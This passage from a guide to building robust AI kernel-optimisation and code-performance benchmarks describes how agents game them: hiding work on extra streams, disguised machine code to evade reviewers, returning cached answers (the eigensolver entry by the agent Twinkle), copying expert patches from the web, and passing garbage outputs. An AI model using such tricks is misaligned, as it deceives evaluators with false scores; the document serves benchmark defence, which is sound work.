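The developers admit that the timer remains vulnerable because it shares memory with the candidate. Compiled code in the candidate could in principle find the timer's data and change it. They think a language model is unlikely to write such a sophisticated attack. That assumption now looks weaker, because Lin and colleagues found submissions containing ready-made machine code disguised as text, apparently to get past reviewers who read only the source. Loading hidden machine code isn't enough to corrupt a timer, but it is one of the harder steps. In *Harden checker and warmup behavior*, GitHub user josusanmartin (2026) recommends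 validating the results outside the candidate's process and not relying on secrets stored within it.

A designer can also avoid the problem by timing a longer operation that includes the kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) has 31 tasks taken from real changes to AI software. It installs each kernel in the software that serves a language model, and a client in another process, whose clock the kernel cannot alter, measures how long the model takes to respond. If a kernel hides work on another stream, that work either delays the response or finishes too late and corrupts it.

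External timing is less sensitive to kernel speedups, because the kernel is only a small part of what the client measures. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the response time and a candidate makes it twice as fast, the whole response becomes only 1.026× as fast. The benchmark's speedups vary by about 1% between runs, so an excellent kernel might barely stand out from the noise. External timing suits a designer who cares about the finished product, and it is also a useful check on a kernel whose internal timing looks too good.

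### Checking the timer after the run

If the timer must share a process with the candidate, the harness should check that the timing functions are still the original ones. Lin and colleagues record the memory addresses of the important functions before the candidate runs and compare them afterwards. A changed address means something has replaced the function. Gao and colleagues apply the same principle on Huawei's chips and reject any run whose timing or profiling code they can no longer trust.

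This check adds little overhead and catches the usual form of the attack, but it runs at only two moments, so a candidate that replaced a function and then put the original back would pass. It would also miss a function whose contents changed while its address stayed the same. A compiled timing loop has fewer replaceable parts, so the two defences work better together. Searching the source code for attempts to replace timing functions also helps, although it can't detect attempts made in machine code.

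### Waiting for all the work to finish

Even a timer that hasn't been tampered with gives a false time if it stops before the work is done, as happened with the CUDA-L1 programs that moved work to other streams. Lin and colleagues wait for the GPU to finish, ban extra streams, and count the active threads in case the program has moved work to a thread that the timer doesn't track.

Waiting for the GPU would not have caught one of their submissions, which used a CUDA graph, NVIDIA's name for a recorded series of kernel launches. The kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the answer was correct after the recording step but the recording was empty. Each timed replay did nothing and took almost no time, leaving no work to wait for. To catch this, the harness would have had to clear the output before a timed replay and check it afterwards. Lin and colleagues class the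 case as an exploit, though a programmer could make the same mistake by forgetting to pass on the stream.

In February 2026, nataliakokoromyti reported a flaw in a GPU MODE benchmark that timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15 (*Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*). A candidate could collect all 15 problems, solve them in one launch and return stored results for the other 14 calls. The proposed fix times each call separately, waits for the GPU after each one and checks every answer.

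Under the proposal, each extra wait was supposed to add about 5 microseconds. When another contributor tried the fix on a kernel known to be legitimate, its measured time rose from about 23 microseconds to 266, and nearly all of the 266 was overhead from the harness. With that much overhead, the ranking would depend more on how much time the test added to each kernel than on how fast the kernel was.

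The same contributor suggested a lighter check. The harness samples the output when a call returns, then samples the same places again after the whole batch has finished. If the values have changed, the candidate returned before finishing its work. This check caught the known exploit and added only 13.9% to the time. It is reliable only if the benchmark bans extra streams, and it could occasionally miss a change because it checks only some of the values.

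### Closing off known solutions

Isolation inside the machine does not stop an agent from copying a fast program that someone else has already written. This matters most for tasks built from public software, such as those in GSO and SWE-fficiency, where an agent can match the expert by finding and copying the expert's patch from the project's later history.

The best measurements of how often agents copy existing solutions come from bug-fixing benchmarks, which have the same weakness as timing benchmarks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A model judge read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the copy of the project's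 history supplied with the task.

Cursor then closed both routes. Its stricter harness replaces the history with a single entry for the current code before the agent starts. It restores the original history for scoring. The harness also blocks network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

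Some of that fall could come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. However, the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which suggests that the tasks remained solvable without the web. The newer models seem to have been much better at finding answers. Jain also found that the gap depended on the prompt and that telling the agent to work without stopping led to more attempts.

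Timing benchmarks need a stricter version of the package rule because a later release of a library may contain the expert's improvement, and an agent with access to a package site could download it. The designer should allow only the exact versions that the task needs, and should also check the test environment for newer copies. In one of Jain's examples, the environment included a version of a program built after the bug had been fixed. When the agent could not reproduce the bug, it worked out that a fix existed and went looking for it.

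A benchmark meant to test how well an agent uses a real project's history, or the web, has good reason to allow access to them. Jain asks evaluators to decide which ability they want to measure and to report the access they allowed. Open access makes a high score almost impossible to interpret on a timing benchmark whose target is an expert's patch.

### What the restrictions cost honest programs

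Extra streams are a normal optimisation that lets a GPU copy data while it calculates, or run several small kernels at once. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their ban may put a candidate at a disadvantage by preventing it from fully reproducing the compiled baseline program. They accept this because the large kernels in language models gain little from extra streams. The argument is weaker for small kernels, which leave more of the GPU idle. Gao and colleagues also restrict submissions that use several streams, because their tools cannot yet reliably detect every stream in every software version. A designer whose tools can do so may be better off permitting extra streams and waiting for all of them to finish.

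A harness's memory management can also be unfair to some kernels. NVIDIA's harness uses PyTorch's default GPU memory allocator, which keeps freed memory for reuse. On tasks that need more than half of the GPU's memory, this may leave too little for a kernel written with another library. Lin and colleagues suggest turning off this behaviour or writing the reference implementation without PyTorch, but either change could make the benchmark less compatible or harder to maintain.

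There is no clean way yet to handle precompiled code. Banning it would exclude legitimate programs that come with compiled libraries, while allowing it lets candidate programs contain hidden behavior. Gao and colleagues leave such cases to policy and manual review. On their official machines, they also block candidates from calling Huawei's own finished version of the operation they were supposed to implement. Private machines do not automatically have this protection, so their scores deserve less trust than official ones.

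Thread limits need similar care because ordinary libraries start their own threads. The harness should compare the program's thread count with that of a legitimate program rather than treat every new thread as cheating.

Each restriction therefore needs a test on honest programs. These programs must still pass, since the hardened KernelBench harness at first rejected every honest solution. Their times also need checking, because the kernel that slowed from 23 to 266 microseconds was still correct, and only a comparison of its times exposed the fault in the harness. nataliakokoromyti included such a comparison in the test plan for the fix. The designer should time a varied set of honest programs before and after adding each defence, and reject or redesign any defence that changes their times or ranking by more than the normal variation between runs.

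If a check is too slow to include in every timed run, the harness can use it only in separate, unscored runs. It should choose those runs at random and make them indistinguishable from scored runs, because a program that could predict or detect the checks could do the work only in the checked runs.

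## Getting repeatable times and combining them into a score

Even when nobody interferes with the timer, the same program takes a different time on each run. The main causes and their controls are:

| Cause | Effect on the measured time | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | The chip speeds up or slows down as its power use changes | Lock the clock |
| Heat | A hot chip lowers its own clock | Lock the clock at a speed the chip can sustain |
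| Caches | Data left from an earlier run makes the next run faster | Clear the cache before each run |
| Start-up work | The first runs include loading code and reserving memory | Discard warm-up runs |
| Other jobs | They compete for the processor and memory | Reserve the machine and run one job at a time |
| Launch overhead | A fixed cost hides differences between short kernels | Use longer workloads |
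| Slow drift | The machine changes speed between the baseline and the candidate | Alternate baseline and candidate runs |

SOL-ExecBench uses most of these controls. Lin and colleagues lock the clock of an NVIDIA B200 GPU at 1,500 MHz and run one job at a time on each GPU. The harness runs the candidate ten times without timing it, then times 50 runs. Before each timed run, it writes zeros to a 256 MB block of GPU memory, which pushes older data out of the cache. It does all this three times and reports the mean of the trials. For a kernel that takes 1 millisecond, the 180 runs add up to only about 0.2 seconds.

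A chip that overheats or reaches its power limit can slow down even when its clock speed is locked, so the harness should record the actual clock speed during the timed runs.

Interruptions make runs slower but never faster, which is a reason to prefer the median to the mean. If one run in 50 takes twice as long as the others, the mean rises by 2% and the median stays the same. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 722 kernels, calculates each speedup from medians.

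To reduce the effect of launch overhead, the designer has to change the tasks. When the Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged KernelBench's inputs, the running time of the ReLU task rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, and square matrix multiplication rose from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds. Suppose launching a kernel takes 0.005 milliseconds. On the old ReLU task, a kernel that did the work twice as fast would have taken 0.009 milliseconds instead of 0.013, a measured speedup of only 1.44×. On the enlarged task, the measured speedup would be almost exactly 2×.

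Alternating baseline and candidate runs deals with drift that the other controls miss. If a machine slows steadily by 4% during a session and the harness times the baseline in the first half and the candidate in the second, an identical candidate will appear about 2% slower. *Accelerate Bench* alternates the two programs on reserved processor cores with no network access, and tested this procedure by submitting the unmodified program for each of its 32 tasks. The measured speedups ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×, with a median of 0.999×. Any designer can run this test to see how large an error the whole procedure can make.

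### The smallest speedup that counts

The smallest speedup a benchmark can reliably detect depends on how much the times vary and how many runs there are. If both programs have the same spread, it is approximately:

$$\text{smallest detectable speedup} \approx \exp\left(2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean, and n is the number of timed runs of each program. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Budanaz and colleagues use the same formula to compare AI systems across many kernels.

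| Timed runs of each program | Spread of 1% | Spread of 3% | Spread of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.018× | 1.055× | 1.19× |
| 30 | 1.007× | 1.022× | 1.075× |
| 100 | 1.004× | 1.012× | 1.040× |

The formula optimistically assumes that runs are independent. Runs in one session share the same temperature and often the same memory layout, and adding more runs does not average out these shared effects. The designer should therefore compare the formula's answer with the results for unmodified programs and use whichever threshold is higher. The largest error in *Accelerate Bench*'s test made an unmodified program look about 8% slower. An equal error in the other direction would produce a false speedup of 1.08×, so a threshold of 1.10× would be reasonable there. The benchmark's lowest published target, 1.25×, is above that threshold.

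An optimised program may also have noisier times than the baseline, partly because short runs are easier to disturb. When the same developers replayed one optimised program, its times typically had a spread of 34%, compared with 3.5% for the baseline. With nine runs of each program, the smallest detectable speedup is about 1.05× if both have the baseline's spread, but about 1.38× if the optimised program's spread is 34%. The extra noise hardly matters for a program that is 20 times as fast, but it could produce a false result for one that appears 1.2 times as fast. The designer should therefore measure the spread of both programs.

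A designer can apply this reasoning to each result with a statistical test. Budanaz and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the times from both programs and checks whether the candidate's times fall at the fast end more often than chance would explain. It does not assume that the times follow a bell curve. If the test does not confirm a difference, they count the speedup as 1×, which happened for 215 of 8,764 correct results. Their threshold is fairly lenient, since an unchanged program has up to a 10% chance of being credited with a small false speedup on any one input. With enough runs, the test would confirm even a real gain of 0.2%, so a designer should also require a minimum speedup.

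Comparing AI systems adds another source of variation, because a model may write a different program each time. Budanaz and colleagues ran the same agents 20 times on each of four kernels. On a text-search kernel, one model's speedups ranged from 0.51× to almost 100×, mainly because it chose different algorithms. With one attempt at each of 40 kernels, the team could detect a speed difference between two setups only if it was at least 1.3× for one model and 2× for another. To detect smaller differences, the designer needs more tasks or more attempts at each task, since timing each program more often would not help much.

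On *Accelerate Bench*, which scores models out of 100, judging the same programs again changed a model's score by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation), while new attempts at the tasks changed it by 2.5 points for one model and 4.4 for another. A lead of two or three points from a single attempt at each task is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

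To see how much an agent can gain by keeping its luckiest timing, suppose that none of its versions is faster than the baseline, and that each measured speedup varies around 1× with a standard deviation of 2%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 measurements will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high:

$$1 + 2.51 \times 0.02 \approx 1.05$$

The best of the 100 versions therefore appears 5% faster even though nothing has improved. The expected false gain is about 3% with ten attempts and 6.5% with 1,000. A single version has a 0.6% chance of reaching a measured speedup of 1.05×, but the chance that at least one of 100 reaches it is 46%. An ordinary significance test doesn't solve this, because a test that wrongly passes 5% of unchanged programs will pass about five of the 100.

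Lucky timings can also mislead the agent's search. If the agent records the false 1.05× as its best result, it will probably reject a later version that is really 3% faster, because that version will usually measure about 1.03×.

The remedy is to time the winner again and report only the new time. The luck that helped it win does not carry over, so in this example the new result should be about 1×. Reporting the better of the old and new times would bring some of the bias back. Retiming five finalists and reporting the fastest would too, unless the harness then times that winner once more. The new timing should run in a new process, and preferably in a different session, because some lucky conditions last for a whole session.

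Budanaz and colleagues place no limit on how often an agent can check its program's speed during development. In the mode they recommend for comparing systems, the agent then submits one final program, which the harness times on inputs not used during development.

Baselines need the same treatment. Lin and colleagues chose each baseline by taking the fastest valid program any of their agents had produced. If the stored time for a baseline comes from the lucky run that got it selected, honest candidates will look slower by comparison than they are.

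### Benchmarks that time a program only a few times

Several benchmarks of short Python functions use very few runs. EffiBench and Mercury time each program once, EvalPerf five times and Enamel six. Every task has a standard solution and a supposedly faster one, meant to show that the task can be optimised. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) report running both solutions 30 times each for all 1,538 tasks, on a desktop computer with no other programs running.

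The supposedly faster solution was significantly faster on only 94 tasks, or 6%. The other 1,444 include ties and tasks where that solution broke a test or ran out of time. Even so, a model that matched the supposedly faster solution on most of these tasks would get no measurable credit.

Running the solutions too few times had hidden the problem, but its main causes were the solutions themselves and the test inputs. Le and colleagues examined 308 of the tasks without a significant difference. In 99 of them, the supposedly faster solution made no meaningful change to performance, and in 15 of those it was identical to the standard one. In the other 209, the faster solution used a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were too small to show the benefit.

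One of these tasks is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution checks every group of three, while the faster one checks only pairs. The longest list in the tests had six numbers, which make 20 groups of three. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 166 million groups of three but only about 500,000 pairs, so the difference in running time would be obvious.

The team then had language models write tests with larger inputs. Of 1,345 tasks that had shown no significant difference, 24% or 25% showed one on the new tests, depending on which model wrote the tests. Programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly beat the standard solution on 150 of the 1,538 tasks with the original inputs, but on 680 and 698 with the two new sets. Before releasing a task, a designer should check that a program already known to be better exceeds the minimum speedup on the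 actual test inputs.

### Replaying 740 expert patches

When a benchmark uses an expert's patch as the target, the patch must make the code run faster on the evaluator's machine. Chen and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on all 740 tasks in GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf (which times the existing tests of open-source projects). They replayed every patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors, but their Intel and AMD chips came from different generations.

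| Benchmark | Tasks | Patch faster than the original in all 12 replays | Patch met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Typical variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% | 2.4 points |

SWE-Perf had the least variation but lost the largest share of its tasks, because most of its patches had almost no effect on the measured time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to how its tasks were built. Developers wrote most of the underlying tests to check that code works, and such tests may barely run the code that the patch made faster. SWE-Perf's figures are also more conservative than the others, since it counts only the part of a gain that a statistical test supports.

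GSO's fall to 39 valid tasks is less serious than it looks, because most of the patches that failed the audit were still faster than the original code in every replay. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on every selected test, and a patch failed if it missed this once in 12 replays. An evaluator could keep the consistently faster patches by lowering the required speedup, provided it stayed above the timing noise.

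AI-written improvements can carry over well between machines. Budanaz and colleagues regraded their agents' programs on a machine with a different processor and GPU, leaving out those with code specific to the first machine. Of the rest, 93% to 99% were still correct, depending on the programming language, and the kernels with the largest speedups on one machine tended to have the largest on the other. But the average speedup for C programs was 1.61 times as high on the second machine, so speedups from different machines should not appear in the same ranking.

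Chen and colleagues also looked at the 66 of the 450 valid GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks where no public submission had yet matched the expert's speedup. On these tasks, the best submission typically reached 85% of the expert's speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. Evaluators who use them to compare the strongest systems therefore often need to detect differences of 10 or 15%, so careful timing matters more than it did when most submissions were far behind.

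### Combining the tasks into one score

How speedups are combined can determine which model ranks first. In these invented results, Model A made all five programs faster. Model B made none of them faster but gamed the last one and scored a false 1,000× speedup.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1.2× | 1× |
| Task 2 | 1.5× | 1× |
| Task 3 | 2× | 1× |
| Task 4 | 2× | 1× |
| Task 5 | 3× | 1,000× (false) |
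| **Arithmetic mean** | 1.94× | 200.8× |
| **Geometric mean** | 1.85× | 3.98× |
| **Harmonic mean** | 1.76× | 1.25× |
| **Share of tasks above 1.1×** | 100% | 20% |

One huge speedup can outweigh all the others in an arithmetic mean. The mean is misleading even without gaming. If one program becomes twice as fast and another takes twice as long, the mean speedup is 1.25×, which looks like an overall improvement.

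The geometric mean multiplies the N speedups together and takes the Nth root, so a 2× speedup and a 0.5× slowdown cancel out to 1×. A false 1,000× speedup distorts this score much less than it distorts the arithmetic mean, but in a set of five tasks it still puts Model B first. This distortion shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If 249 of 250 tasks show no change and one shows a false 1,000×, the geometric mean is 1.03× and the arithmetic mean is 5×.

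A threshold count gives the false result no more weight than any other success, so in the set of 250 that result could raise the score by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the count ignores how far a program is above or below the threshold, and noise can push a program across it. The lowest threshold should therefore be higher than the smallest speedup the benchmark can detect.

The harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/speedup. It limits the effect of very large values, but very small ones can lower the score sharply. SWE-fficiency applies it to the model's speedup divided by the expert's, and treats any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. A model that matched the expert on 497 tasks and fell to that minimum on one would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or about 0.33, instead of 1.

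Chen and colleagues found that this happens in practice. For the eight submissions on both leaderboards, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the SWE-fficiency score. A single task carried a third of the weight for Claude Opus 4.5. When they raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight submissions changed rank. They used 0.5 to test the scoring rule, not as a recommended value, and they accept that a benchmark may have good reason to punish severe slowdowns.

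The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings differed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs among those eight submissions. GPT-5 came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's pass-or-fail method reduced the number of differing pairs to six. The scoring rule therefore explains some of the difference, and the tasks probably explain much of the rest.

Another option is to cap each task's score. *Accelerate Bench* uses the share of running time saved, so a 2× speedup scores 50%, 10× scores 90% and 1,000× scores 99.9%. An arithmetic mean is safe for such scores because a false result can add no more than one task's share of the total. Lin and colleagues use one for their own score, which runs from 0 to 1.

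The limit makes it hard to tell a 10× speedup from a 100× one, so *Accelerate Bench* also reports the share of tasks above 1.25×, 2×, 5× and 10×. It compares seven scoring rules on one set of 384 results from 12 agents. Six rules ranked the same agent first, while the seventh, a logarithmic score with no upper limit, ranked a different agent first. Two tasks with very large speedups supplied 38% of all the points under the logarithmic rule, compared with 22% under the time-saved rule.

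The designer also has to decide how to score incorrect programs. Budanaz and colleagues leave them out of the average speedup and report the share of tasks solved alongside it. Both numbers are necessary, because a model could raise its average by failing the tasks where its speedup would have been small. *Accelerate Bench* instead counts a failure as 1× in its geometric mean, which removes that advantage but gives a broken program the same score as a correct one that is no faster.

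A sensible default is to publish the geometric mean with failures counted as 1×, the share of tasks above two or three thresholds, and the time for every task. If the geometric mean is high but few tasks pass even the lowest threshold, a few very large speedups are raising the mean, and someone should inspect them. The designer should choose these rules before seeing any results, since a choice made afterwards could favour a particular model.

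### How controlled times differ from real use

Controls that make times repeatable also make them less realistic. Locking a GPU's processor clock below its normal speed slows a kernel that mostly calculates. It has less effect on a kernel that mostly waits for memory, because the memory has its own clock. So if two kernels do the same job, the one that is faster with the clock locked could be slower in normal use.

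In a working AI model, one operation often leaves its output in the cache for the next. Emptying the cache before every timed run therefore makes kernels that would benefit from this look slower than they would be in real use. Leaving the test data in the cache makes other kernels look too fast, because their data would not have been there in real use.

Longer workloads hide launch overhead, which can matter a great deal in a program that launches thousands of small kernels. The enlarged ReLU task takes about 530 times as long as the old one, so launch overhead barely affects its measured time. Reserving a machine for one job at a time is also expensive, and it leaves out the competition for memory that a program may face on a busy server.

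The designer can keep the controls for the official score and then time the best candidates again under normal conditions, with the clock unlocked and the kernel running inside a complete program. These times will be noisier, so they will need more runs. If the two sets of times rank the candidates differently, users should choose a kernel by the times from the conditions closest to their own.

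## Checking that the timed run did the work

A candidate can produce repeatable times without doing its work while the clock is running. Many harnesses check the output of one run and time another. The original KernelBench harness, for instance, compared outputs on five sets of inputs, then timed 100 more runs without checking their outputs. A candidate could pass the five checks and then skip the work in the timed runs.

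| What the candidate does | Why an ordinary check misses it | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a repeated input and returns a saved answer | The saved answer is correct | New input values for every timed run |
| Looks up a saved answer by its input's memory address | Nobody checks the timed output | New addresses, and checks on timed outputs |
| Returns an object that computes only when compared | The comparison itself triggers the work | Accept only ordinary arrays |
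| Returns memory that still holds the reference's answer | The values are correct | Fill the output with junk beforehand |
| Finishes after the clock has stopped | The answer is complete by the time of the check | Wait for all the work, then stop the clock |
| Skips some of the timed runs | The harness checks other runs | Check timed runs chosen at random |

### The 1.2-millisecond eigensolver

*The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, which Matt Suiche published on 13 July 2026, describes an entry that passed every check without doing the work in a contest from GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers. The account comes from Twinkle, the AI agent that worked on the entry.

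The task was eigendecomposition on an NVIDIA B200 GPU. This operation splits a symmetric matrix $A$ into eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and eigenvalues, which give the amount. With the eigenvectors as the columns of $Q$ and the eigenvalues in $L$, a correct answer satisfies:

$$A = Q\,\mathrm{diag}(L)\,Q^{T}$$

The score was the geometric mean of the times on 13 workloads. The entry took first place with 1.203 milliseconds, and second place had 7.100 milliseconds.

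The harness generated a fixed list of matrices for each workload. It checked the candidate's answers on a copy of each one, then timed the candidate on the same matrices in the same process. During the untimed check, the candidate solved each matrix and saved the answer under a label made from the matrix's shape and 256 of its values. During the timed pass, it made the label again and returned the saved answer. Making labels took most of the 1.203 milliseconds.

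The harness had several defences, but none stopped the candidate from reusing saved answers. The untimed pass used copies, so a lookup by memory address would have failed. The harness also cleared the GPU's cache before each timed pass, but that does not remove answers stored in the GPU's main memory. It checked the output of the timed passes in double precision, but the saved answers passed because they were correct decompositions of the matrices, and checking an output does not show when the candidate calculated it.

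None of these checks caught the entry. The agent's owner saw that its score was nearly six times better than second place and asked how that was possible, and the agent explained that the entry used saved answers. The entry was no longer on the leaderboard when the account appeared. The best version that solved every matrix inside the timed call averaged 29.9 milliseconds. The accepted entry took 39.976 milliseconds and stood in 27th place.

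The fast program was also wrong as a general eigensolver. It gives the same label to two different matrices if they share the 256 sampled values, so it could return one matrix's answer for the other. This error never showed up on the contest's matrices.

### New inputs for every timed run

Twinkle proposes that a candidate should never see a timed input before its timed call, and that the harness should never time the same input twice. The second rule is needed even when inputs are secret, because if the harness repeats one secret matrix 50 times, the candidate can solve it in the first call and return the saved answer in the other 49.

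Some well-defended harnesses do less than this. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before each run and shift each copy's address by 256 bytes, so a candidate can't use the address to recognise an input. The copies hold the same values, though, so this would not have stopped the eigensolver. The team relies on a model judge, which reads the code before it runs, to catch candidates that recognise inputs by their contents.

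Gao and colleagues offer a second accuracy trial with newly generated inputs. It adds 0.01 to every decimal number in case the candidate has learned to recognise the random seed. The leaderboard leaves this trial off by default. A candidate that solves each new input once and saves the answer would still pass both trials, so the timed runs need new inputs too.

New input values expose a saved answer only if they change the correct answer by more than the permitted error. *CUDA-L1* reports that during training, some candidates returned an answer saved from a different input, and a few passed because the two answers were close enough. Suppose a task averages a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The result is nearly always within 0.001 of 0.5, so if the permitted error is 0.01, an answer saved from an earlier input will nearly always pass. Before using a task, the designer should run the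 reference on two inputs and confirm that the correctness check rejects each answer when it is submitted for the other input.

For programs that run for seconds, the harness can also start a new process for every timed run, which removes anything the candidate kept in memory. Ma and colleagues automatically rewrite their timing scripts to do this. Each run then repeats start-up work such as loading libraries, which would take much longer than running a short kernel. The harness must also stop the candidate from saving answers to disk.

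Saving answers to reuse is sometimes good engineering. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which describes a test of systems that run trained AI models, gives the example of a translation service that often receives the phrase "I love you". The benchmark bans saved answers anyway, because the share of repeated requests varies widely between applications and a large system could store the whole test set. To enforce the ban, the benchmark times a system on inputs that are all different and again on inputs that include repeats. If the system is significantly faster with repeats, it is probably saving answers.

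That comparison would have exposed the eigensolver without anyone reading its code. Hardware benchmarks now routinely use such tests. MLPerf, for example, requires each submitter to run compliance tests and upload the logs, although it treats an anomaly as a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

Twinkle suggests some other tests that take little compute. The harness can look for a first call that is much slower than later ones, or for GPU memory that the candidate keeps between calls. It can also supply more inputs than the candidate can store. The eigensolver limited its store to about 900 MiB, and the eigenvectors for its largest workload took 640 MiB, so a second set of that size would not have fit. A benchmark meant to represent a service with many repeated requests can report separate times for new and repeated inputs.

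### Outputs that are not ready when the clock stops

A candidate can return an object that looks like an array but holds only the instructions for computing one. The computation happens when the harness compares the object with the correct answer, after the clock has stopped. *CUDA-L1* lists five checks against this. The output must be a PyTorch array, have the standard type, be on the right device, have memory allocated to it and have a valid address.

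The type check has to be strict. As Gao and colleagues explain, Python's usual test also accepts custom variants of a type, and a variant can put off its work. The harness should compare the type itself rather than its name, because a program can give its own type any name. These checks take almost no time and can run after the clock stops, as long as they run before any comparison of values.

An ordinary array may also be unfinished if the GPU is still working on it, possibly in a hidden stream. Waiting for all GPU work to finish before stopping the clock prevents this. But on the GPU MODE benchmark that timed 15 calls together, waiting after every call swamped the time of a short kernel. A lighter check suggested there samples the output twice, taking 256 to 1,024 values each time, and compares a weighted sum of each sample as a checksum. If 1% of the output changes between the two samples,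 checking 256 random positions misses the change about 8% of the time, and checking 1,024 almost never misses it.

Even a full check after every call does not prove that the calls were independent. The contributor who measured the overhead of nataliakokoromyti's fix pointed out in the discussion that a candidate could still solve several problems together, as long as each answer was in place before its check. The harness can prevent this by withholding each input until the previous call has finished.

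*RealisticTritonBench* gets similar protection from the software around the kernel. The next operation uses each output immediately, thousands of times on changing data, so missing or outdated results soon spoil the language model's answers.

### Memory that already holds the answer

PyTorch may reuse freed GPU memory without erasing it, which is why the do-nothing kernels that the Scaling Intelligence Lab found could pass. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (*Kevin*, 2025) found a subtler form of this flaw when they used KernelBench's tasks to train a kernel-writing model. A kernel that computed only part of its output could pass because the harness had just run the reference, and the correct values for the rest were still in memory.

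Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate first. Zhong and colleagues list another instance, a triangular matrix multiplication produced by a system from the company Sakana AI.

Running the candidate before the reference takes no extra work, but in a loop the reference's answer from one round is still in memory when the candidate runs in the next. This is harmless only if the new input has a clearly different answer. A more reliable defence is to fill the output with junk before each run. For decimal numbers, the best junk is NaN ("not a number"), a value that does not equal anything, including itself. Zeros are a poor choice because they are often correct. For example, about half of ReLU's outputs are zero when its inputs are evenly spread around zero.

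This works directly when the harness supplies the output array. If the candidate allocates its own array, the harness can overwrite the reference's answer before freeing the memory that holds it or, as Lin and colleagues do, calculate the answer in another process.

A kernel that leaves part of its output unwritten may have a bug. *Omokage* (2026), a study of how AI agents optimise scientific programs on GPUs, counts the use of leftover data as gaming only if it improves speed or score. If a program reads old data by mistake and each call still takes as long as before, the study classes it as a correctness bug. The harness should reject the program in either case, but the distinction affects any reported rate of gaming.

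### The 104× kernel and exact repeats

Filling the output with junk does not catch a kernel that reads garbage from somewhere else and writes a plausible result. In January 2026, Wafer's agent combined three operations from a KernelBench task into one kernel for AMD's MI300X GPU. The last operation was softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of a fast on-chip memory, 256 bytes more than the chip allows, but AMD's software launched it anyway. The kernel used memory it had never initialised and returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds, an apparent speedup of 104.89×.

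The garbage output passed the correctness gate because the permitted error was too large for softmax. Each row's 16,384 outputs added up to 1, so they averaged about 0.00006. The gate allowed an absolute error of 0.001, roughly 16 times that average. Even an output of all zeros would have passed wherever the correct values were below 0.001.

The team noticed the kernel because it finished in 0.020 milliseconds, which is too short even for the matrix multiplication in the task. When they tested it again by hand, it still passed every existing check, but it would not run on a newer version of AMD's software. Wafer then added a check, meant to work on either version, that runs a kernel repeatedly on the same input and requires the outputs to match exactly. The kernel's garbage output changed from run to run, so it failed. The new check needed few extra runs, because the harness already ran each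 kernel several times to compare timings and had been discarding the outputs.

Checking that repeated runs on the same input give identical outputs catches only errors that vary between runs. A kernel that always returned zeros or a saved answer would pass. The check also needs the same input more than once, so it should be done in separate, untimed runs.

The underlying fault was that the permitted error was too large. Gao and colleagues measure errors relative to the correct value. For FP32, the average error must be below about 0.012% and the largest below about 0.12%, with separate rules for values so close to zero that percentages mean little. Garbage like Wafer's would almost certainly fail these limits.

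An exact-repeat rule can also reject legitimate kernels, because rounding makes a result depend on the order of the additions. In FP32, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. Some fast kernels let thousands of threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the last bits of the answer vary between runs. *Omokage* tells its reviewers never to count such differences as defects.

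A better rule is to measure how much several honest kernels vary, allow slightly more than that, and send any larger difference to a reviewer. Gao and colleagues use a similar comparison for values close to zero. They count the errors in the candidate's output and in the output of the reference run on an ordinary processor at the same precision, and accept up to twice as many from the candidate.

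### The order of a timed run

A sound harness repeats these steps for every timed run:

1. **Prepare the input.** Generate new values, place them at a new address and keep a private copy where the candidate cannot change it.
2. **Clear the state.** Fill the output with junk, then clear the cache, because filling the output leaves some of it there. Wait until the GPU is idle.
3. **Start the clock.**
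4. **Run the candidate once.**
5. **Wait for all its work,** including any on other streams.
6. **Stop the clock.**
7. **Verify the output.** Check its type, then compare its values with the correct answer for the private copy. Calculate that answer now or in another process, so that it is never in memory the candidate can reuse.

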